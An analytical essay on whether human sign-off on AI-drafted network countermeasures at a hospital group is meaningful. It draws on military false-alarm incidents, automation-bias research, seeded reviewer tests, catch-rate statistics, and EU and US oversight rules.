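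The Vincennes case also shows that a crew can have the evidence and fail to use it. The aircraft's altitude was on the consoles, but the officer with the best chance to check it relied on a colleague's word. The Norwegian rocket is a different kind of exception, because Russia's leaders held back even though the warning crew lacked the one document that would have explained the launch. The leaders had time to wait and, in 1995, little reason to expect an American attack.

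The default action only partly explains these incidents. The Vincennes, and probably the Gettysburg, could not have fired a missile unless somebody decided to. The crews were inclined to fire because they believed that doing nothing could get them killed. The Vincennes's rules of engagement also told commanders not to wait until they were shot at. The automatic default was decisive in the F-18 case. For the Tornado, the Ministry of Defence says that the crew launched the missile, while Hawley attributes both accidents to the Army's reliance on automatic mode.

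Waiting was sometimes safer than it looked. It would probably have saved the Tornado without harming the battery, but crews couldn't know this in advance. In May 1987, the frigate USS Stark had not fired a shot when an Iraqi jet hit it with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. In response, the Navy gave commanders clearer authority to fire first, and the Vincennes was operating under those rules a year later.

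The two groups also had different reasons to expect a real attack, since the Gettysburg's crew had seen real missiles that night and nobody at NORAD had ever seen a nuclear attack. Mistakenly retaliating would also have been far worse than mistakenly shooting at an aircraft. With so few incidents, we can't separate these influences from the effect of independent evidence.

### Cases that became famous for how they ended

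We can't tell from these incidents how often people judge such warnings well. Air defence crews that correctly shoot down a missile or spare an airliner are seldom investigated at length. More than 30 US warships had taken part in the Navy's recent combat operations by the time it published the Gettysburg report. To calculate an error rate, we would need to know how many aircraft and missiles all their crews judged, and how many of those judgements were close. Hawley reports that two of 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 war hit friendly aircraft. That is a terrible rate, but it comes from a few weeks of one war.

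Hart and Goldwater give better figures for nuclear warnings. In the 18 months to the end of June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, nearly seven a day. They held another 147 to assess possible threats to North America, and only four events led to the next level of conference. The famous alarms are a tiny and unusual part of this record. The officers also had far more practice at rejecting false warnings than most engineers will have at judging AI-drafted countermeasures.

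Every warning in the full record was false, so an officer who dismissed them all without looking would have been right each time. We can't tell from this record how quickly the same people would have recognised a real attack. Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause people to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have coped if an enemy had fed stray data into the system before a real attack. Someone who wanted to attack a hospital group could likewise try setting off a few false alarms first.

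Famous cases can also lead organisations to overcorrect. After the F-18 accident, the US Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. No more ballistic missiles came, which Hawley calls lucky because there often isn't time to get permission to stop one. A hospital group that had just been harmed by a bad countermeasure might similarly require three signatures for the next one, and find out that this takes too long only when a fast attack arrived.

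### What carries over to a new countermeasure

Nearly everyone in these incidents had to decide whether a threat was real. Other people had designed, tested and rehearsed the responses long before. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, did not have to work out what an interceptor would do to an aircraft. The duty engineer has to judge both the threat and a countermeasure that an AI has just drafted.

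The F-18 accident comes closest to that position, because the officer misjudged the response as well as the threat. Combining automatic mode with launchers on standby was a recent improvisation. The officer gave a familiar order and either didn't know or had forgotten what it would do in that mode. More evidence about the false track might have prevented the order, but so might a plain warning that any launcher made ready would fire at once. This supports the effects screen for the hospital group, if the screen reflects how the network is configured that night.

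Independent evidence should help the engineer too, if it appears where the engineer is already looking. Network logs that show ransomware traffic without relying on the AI's summary would serve the same purpose as the direct sensor data at Strategic Air Command. But the logs would confirm only the attack, not the drafted countermeasure's side effects.

The screen also needs to distinguish a negative answer from no answer. The Patriot battery and the Gettysburg both received no valid IFF reply from a friendly aircraft, and a faulty IFF system can produce the same result as an enemy aircraft. If the hospital group's equipment inventory is offline, "No medical devices found" would be dangerously misleading, so the screen should show "Inventory unavailable" to give the engineer a reason to phone radiology.

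Someone convinced that an attack is under way may not be the best judge of how to respond. Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the job of deciding whether an attack was happening from the job of responding to it, though they acknowledged that there had been little or no formal study of this. A hospital group could do the same by having the duty engineer assess the attack while an on-call colleague checks what the drafted countermeasure would disrupt. With only ten minutes available, the colleague would have to be on the phone before the draft was ready.

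Petrov and the officers at NORAD had a clear idea of what a real nuclear attack should look like, so they had reason to doubt a warning that showed only five missiles or a missile count that changed randomly. An engineer reviewing a new countermeasure has no similarly clear idea of what a sound one should look like.

The engineer also cannot adopt a rule of always waiting when in doubt. Waiting was the right choice in every nuclear false alarm because there were no missiles. With real ransomware, the engineer can safely wait only if a holding action is already in place.

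## How to tell a real approval from a rubber stamp

The officers at Strategic Air Command could reject a false warning because they had direct sensor data, knew how to read it and had the authority to end the alert. A duty engineer who lacks any one of these may have no real way to reject a draft.

An organisation can check beforehand whether its reviewers would be able to refuse a draft. It can also use test drafts to measure whether their decisions depend on how sound a draft is, since nobody can rerun a real attack with a different draft to find out whether a sign-off was a rubber stamp.

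### Five conditions to check in advance

A reviewer needs time to read the draft, evidence that the drafting AI didn't supply, the competence to use that evidence, the authority to refuse, and no penalty for refusing. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, gives a similar list in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): a means of intervening, access to relevant information, freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role.

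| Condition | How to check it before an attack | The duty engineer at 2:10 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read | Time several engineers on drafts of similar length | Barely enough, with two minutes to read and two to check |
| Evidence from outside the AI | Trace where each line on the screen comes from | Yes on the effects screen, no on the reasoning screen |
| Competence | Ask the engineer to find what uses an old service, without AI | Knows firewalls but not the scanners |
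| Authority to refuse | Find the written rule that allows a rejection or a hold | Doubtful if the rule only mentions approval |
| No penalty for refusing | Ask what happened to the last person who refused | Unknown if nobody ever has |

The last two conditions are the easiest to meet only on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. The EDPS reports that advisers had the authority to change the software's choice, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices sent to welfare recipients, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued.

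The duty engineer could face an informal penalty for rejecting a draft. If they reject one that passed the verifier and the malware then destroys patient records, managers will ask why they overruled the verifier, but if they approve it and the scanners fail, they can point to the verifier's pass. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a formal power to stop the whole system without risk of reprisal. The hospital group could also require its managers to investigate bad approvals as thoroughly as bad rejections.

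A lack of time also changes who is at fault. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which people don't consult readily available evidence, from a strong form, in which they see contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. They argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload are neither. An engineer who ignores a nurse's warning about the scanners has a bias to correct, but if finding the scanners would have taken an hour the engineer didn't have, the problem is the deadline, and more training in automation bias won't help.

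Most of these conditions depend on the employer. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare two air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which the Vincennes carried. They conclude that the Army's training and rules favoured trust in the machine, while the Navy's favoured trust in people. Both services shot down aircraft by mistake, so a policy of trusting people doesn't rule out such errors either.

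### What the approval log shows

An engineer can meet all five conditions and still click "approve" without looking. Examining the log is the easiest way to detect this, but each of the usual measures can mislead.

A high approval rate may just mean that most drafts are good, as with a coding agent's permission requests. The EDPS checklist suggests tracking how often people override a system, which is useful for noticing sudden changes. But making the override rate a target would be harmful, because an engineer who needed two more rejections this quarter could reject two sound drafts.

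A short decision time is stronger evidence of a rubber stamp than a long one is of a real approval. The effects screen for the hospital draft has about 120 words, which takes about half a minute to read at the typical adult speed of roughly 240 words a minute. An engineer who approves it after eight seconds can't have read it. Testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, uses the term "quasi-automation" for a process in which somebody looks at each decision for three to five seconds. The doctors at Cigna reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each claim.

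A long decision time proves much less, because the engineer may have left the screen open while answering the phone. Locking the "approve" button for 30 seconds would make the figures look better without making anyone read. Recording whether the engineer opened the list of affected machines would be more useful, although people can also open a list without reading it.

Written reasons have a similar weakness, because an engineer can copy an acceptable one, such as "Blocks the malware's traffic, verifier passed", from the AI's summary. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that organisations can justify almost any oversight arrangement after the event. The same is true of a single approval. A better form might ask for a prediction, such as which department will notice the change first. Somebody can check a prediction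 the next morning, and an engineer who hasn't thought about the draft's effects will struggle to write one.

### Fake weapons in real bags

Airport screeners look at X-rays of thousands of bags and hardly ever see a weapon, so an airport learns almost nothing from an ordinary shift about who would catch one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener decides as usual, and the software then reveals that the weapon was fake. Over several months, the airport can work out each screener's catch rate, and screeners get feedback that real work seldom gives them.

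This is a seeded test, like the trial in which 1,053 people each saw one dangerous command. Seeding also gives some protection, because a screener who expects a fake weapon has a reason to keep looking.

People miss rare targets more often than common ones. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage scans.

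| Share of images that contained a tool | Share of tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

After many images without a target, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. Wolfe's group later attributed the increase in misses mainly to this demand for stronger evidence, and found that people remained almost as able to tell targets from clutter. Some misses are also slips. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that the increase almost disappeared when people could correct their last answer, though Wolfe's group still found it with images more like real bags.

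Some leniency is sensible when faulty drafts are rare or a verifier has already passed the draft. But an engineer who has just approved 30 sound drafts may reject the next one only if its fault is very obvious.

Wolfe's group also found that short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a better threshold when targets became rare again. The hospital group could start each on-call week with six short practice drafts, three of them harmful, and give the answers straight away. Nobody seems to have tried this with countermeasures. It would probably also increase wrong rejections, and it can't help an engineer who has no way to find out about the scanners.

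A fake draft is harder to use safely than a fake weapon. Reading one during a real attack would waste minutes, and the system must never apply one, even if the engineer approves it. NORAD's 1979 false alarm began when simulated attack data got into the live system, so the hospital group should keep its test drafts away from the real firewall. The EDPS checklist limits planted errors to tests that don't harm anyone or disrupt the operators' work.

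Each harmful test draft should already have passed the verifier, as in any trial of the catch rate. Real accidents are a good source of faults for these drafts.

### Ten out of twenty

Suppose the hospital group's engineers reject 10 of 20 harmful test drafts. The best estimate of their catch rate is 50 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 27 to 73 per cent. They would catch 10 or more in only about one in 40 such tests if their true rate were 27 per cent, and 10 or fewer just as rarely if it were 73 per cent.

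The interval includes 29.5 per cent, the break-even rate in the invented example, so even this respectable result doesn't quite settle whether the review is worthwhile. Catching 50 of 100 harmful test drafts would narrow the interval to between 40 and 60 per cent. At one a month, however, 100 drafts would take more than eight years, and the AI, the verifier and most of the engineers would have changed by then. Several hospital groups could pool their results, but the combined average would show little about any one engineer.

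The test also needs sound drafts, to measure how often engineers wrongly reject them. Subtracting this wrong-rejection rate from the catch rate shows how much an engineer's decisions depend on whether the draft is sound. An engineer who catches 50 per cent of harmful drafts and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound ones has a gap of 45 percentage points, while one who catches 14 per cent and wrongly rejects 5 per cent has a gap of 9. An engineer with a gap of zero approves sound and harmful drafts equally often, so their approval gives no information about whether a draft is sound.

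Serious attacks on a hospital group are rare, so nearly all of this evidence has to come from drills. Like Anthropic's testers, engineers in a drill may be less careful because nothing is at stake, or more careful because they know it is a test. An unannounced drill at two in the morning would be more realistic, but it would disrupt people's sleep and might lead them to mistake a real attack for another drill.

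Drills are therefore more reliable for identifying weak reviewers than good ones. An engineer who misses the scanners in a quiet room, knowing there is a fault to find, will probably miss them during a real incident, when the wards are calling. Even an engineer who finds them in the drill might miss them under that pressure.

### What the rules demand

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems. Under the current text (European Commission, *Article 14*), overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

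These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

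Article 14 may not cover the hospital group's AI. One high-risk category covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Act explains in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* that components used solely for cybersecurity don't count. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists software that watches an electricity grid's network for intruders as an example outside the category. The comparison isn't perfect, because that software only raises alerts while the hospital group's AI drafts changes that can disconnect a scanner, but Article 14 could still well leave out the draft for which human oversight would matter most.

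The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, sets a stricter standard for what counts as a human decision. Article 22 restricts decisions about individuals that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* explains that an organisation can't avoid the restriction by having employees rubber-stamp the output. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), quotes the guidelines, which require the oversight to be more than "a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

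The Dutch regulator wrote in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that nobody had yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the regulator's later guidance says that reviewers must consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's own inputs. The scanners are one such factor. But a firewall rule isn't normally a decision about an individual, so the GDPR standard is useful here mainly as a model. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a proposal to weaken that standard had disappeared from a draft compromise between EU governments.

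The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 version doesn't require a person to approve every shot. It allows supervised systems to defend a ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. It also requires realistic testing and training. The directive's basic terms are in dispute, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions.

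None of these rules sets a minimum review time or catch rate, so almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Part of the difficulty in setting a concrete standard, according to Langer, Lazar and Baum, is that an inspector can easily check for a stop button and a training course, but neither shows that the oversight works. Testing real reviewers would show whether it works, but that takes money and expertise, and results from one workplace may not apply in another.

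A single legal minimum for the catch rate would be hard to justify, because the break-even rate in the invented example rises from 13.5 to 69.5 per cent as delay becomes more harmful. A law could instead require each organisation to measure and publish its reviewers' catch rate and explain why the review is worth the delay.

### Green's and Elish's objections

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green makes a more basic objection, that people mostly can't do what oversight policies ask of them. Green reached this conclusion after surveying 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. The policies then do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can point to the person who makes the final decision to defend an algorithm it couldn't otherwise defend.

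According to the EDPS, IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended some unsafe cancer treatments. Its suppliers assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many lacked the time or the understanding to challenge the system.

The hospital group could make the same mistake by buying a cheaper AI because an engineer must approve every draft. Suppose the engineer catches 60 per cent of harmful drafts. If 5 per cent of drafts are harmful, the ones the engineer misses cause a loss of 2 units per draft, averaged over all drafts. If 20 per cent of the cheaper AI's drafts are harmful, the average loss rises to 8 units. The engineer now catches more harmful drafts, but the hospitals lose four times as much.

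Green wants agencies to show first that an algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and then to get democratic approval. Under the EDPS checklist, which partly matches Green's view, organisations shouldn't deploy a system if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. The objection is weaker when an organisation would use the system with or without a reviewer. Michigan's fraud accusations were wrong much less often when a person took part, though the agency should never have relied on that system.

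Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, calls an operator a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television show. The EDPS notes that investigators criticised both the driver's distraction and Uber's failure to guard against it. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but didn't charge the company. The driver did do something wrong, so the case is an imperfect example of how the last person to touch a system is the easiest one to blame.

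If the scanners go down, only the duty engineer's name will be on the approval. The hospital group should also record the names of the people who left scanners out of the specification, chose the AI and set the ten-minute limit, since their decisions left the engineer with two minutes to check.

### What a signature is worth if it catches little

A defender of human approval can accept most of these criticisms and still want a person to sign. A countermeasure that cuts off scanners harms some patients to protect others. Somebody with a recognised right to make that choice should make it, and a verifier can't give anyone that right. Patients and courts also need a person who can explain what happened. On this view, the sign-off is valuable even if the reviewer finds few faults.

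Being answerable may also make people check more. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found less automation bias among participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But those participants had information they could check. Making the engineer answerable won't add the missing information about the scanners to the screen.

The case for legitimate authority depends on the reviewer knowing what the choice is. An engineer who reads on the effects screen that radiology will lose four devices, and approves anyway to save the patient records, has made a hard decision that somebody had to make. With the reasoning screen, the same engineer approves a firewall rule without deciding to delay anyone's brain scan, so nobody has exercised authority over that harm, even though the log contains a signature. Even with the effects screen,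 a medical director may be the right person to make the choice, since engineers don't ordinarily decide which patients wait.

Accountability doesn't always require waiting for someone to approve each change, either. When no attack is under way, the hospital group's chief executive could sign a policy that lets the system apply verified, easily reversible firewall changes without further approval. The chief executive would then be answerable for those changes, with more authority than the engineer and more time to think. In the invented example, a reviewer who catches 14 per cent of harmful drafts makes the hospitals worse off by about 0.8 units per draft on average. The policy would avoid that loss and keep most of the accountability.

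The need for someone to be accountable justifies naming a person, but it does little to justify delaying a countermeasure. The delay is easier to defend when the reviewer catches enough faults, or when the draft involves choosing between harms and nobody could have made that choice in advance.

### Changing what the reviewer has to decide

If the engineer can't judge the whole draft in ten minutes, the hospital group can change the task, for example by adding a second reviewer. In the earlier invented figures, the engineer caught 20 per cent of the faults that the verifier missed, and a reviewer from radiology caught 70 per cent. If they work independently and either can reject the draft, together they catch 76 per cent. But they also wrongly reject nearly 10 per cent of sound drafts instead of 5. Using both reviewers therefore saves about 1.9 units per draft, slightly less than the 2.0 saved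 by the radiology reviewer alone.

One well-chosen reviewer can be better than two with equal vetoes. That favours splitting the work, as Hart and Goldwater recommended for missile warnings. Each reviewer should answer before seeing the other's view, since the second may otherwise just repeat the first. The EDPS checklist also calls for a way to break ties, which the group would have to agree on beforehand.

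Another remedy is to make approvals expire. The engineer might approve the firewall rule for one hour, after which it lapses unless somebody renews it. The engineer doesn't have to predict every effect, because by renewal a radiologist may have phoned to report missing scans. Suppose a harmful draft causes 10 units of damage an hour for ten hours unless someone stops it. If the engineer catches 80 per cent of such drafts at the one-hour renewal, the average damage falls from 100 units to 28.

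Expiry has its own dangers. If the engineer is busy when the hour ends, the firewall reopens and the malware can spread, so a prepared countermeasure should replace the rule when it expires. Engineers can also start clicking through renewals without thinking, especially when a long attack produces a dozen of them. And expiry doesn't help with irreversible actions, such as wiping a server.

Limiting the scope of an approval gives the engineer less to judge. The engineer could allow a block on one service between two named hospitals and require the AI to ask again before extending it. The US weapons directive similarly requires an autonomous weapon to complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. Software outside the AI should enforce such limits, since an AI that misjudged the countermeasure might misjudge its limits too.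 If the limits are too tight, the countermeasure may not stop the malware from spreading, and the engineer may face 30 small requests instead of one large one. Gradual rollout limits the scope automatically, but a narrow approval also keeps the AI from trying anything the engineer never saw.

The most promising change is to make more of the judgements before the attack. Larry Lewis, of the research group CNA, recommended this for military targeting in 2018. He points out that people, too, are bad at the final decision to fire, although discussions of autonomous weapons often treat human control over that decision as the main safeguard. Misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men.

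From 2009, planners in the international force in Afghanistan used surveillance to learn in advance what normal civilian activity looked like in an area, so that soldiers had less to work out during an operation. Lewis reports that civilian casualties fell with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. Other things in the war were changing at the same time, so earlier planning may not have caused the whole improvement.

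The hospital group can do something very similar. Its equivalent of normal civilian activity is a record of which machines normally use each service, and that record would have revealed the scanners. In the same quiet week, the medical director could decide which equipment must never lose its connection, how long the rest can go without one, and whom to call about exceptions. The verifier could then check every draft against those decisions.

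Some decisions can't be made in advance, such as whether a burst of traffic is ransomware or a backup, or whether a new draft will stop the attack. Decisions made in advance also go out of date. A hospital that buys a new scanner, for example, may forget to add it to the list. But if the list is current, the engineer at 2:10 a.m. can use the two minutes to check whether the draft fits the attack, because radiology has already answered the question about its scanners.
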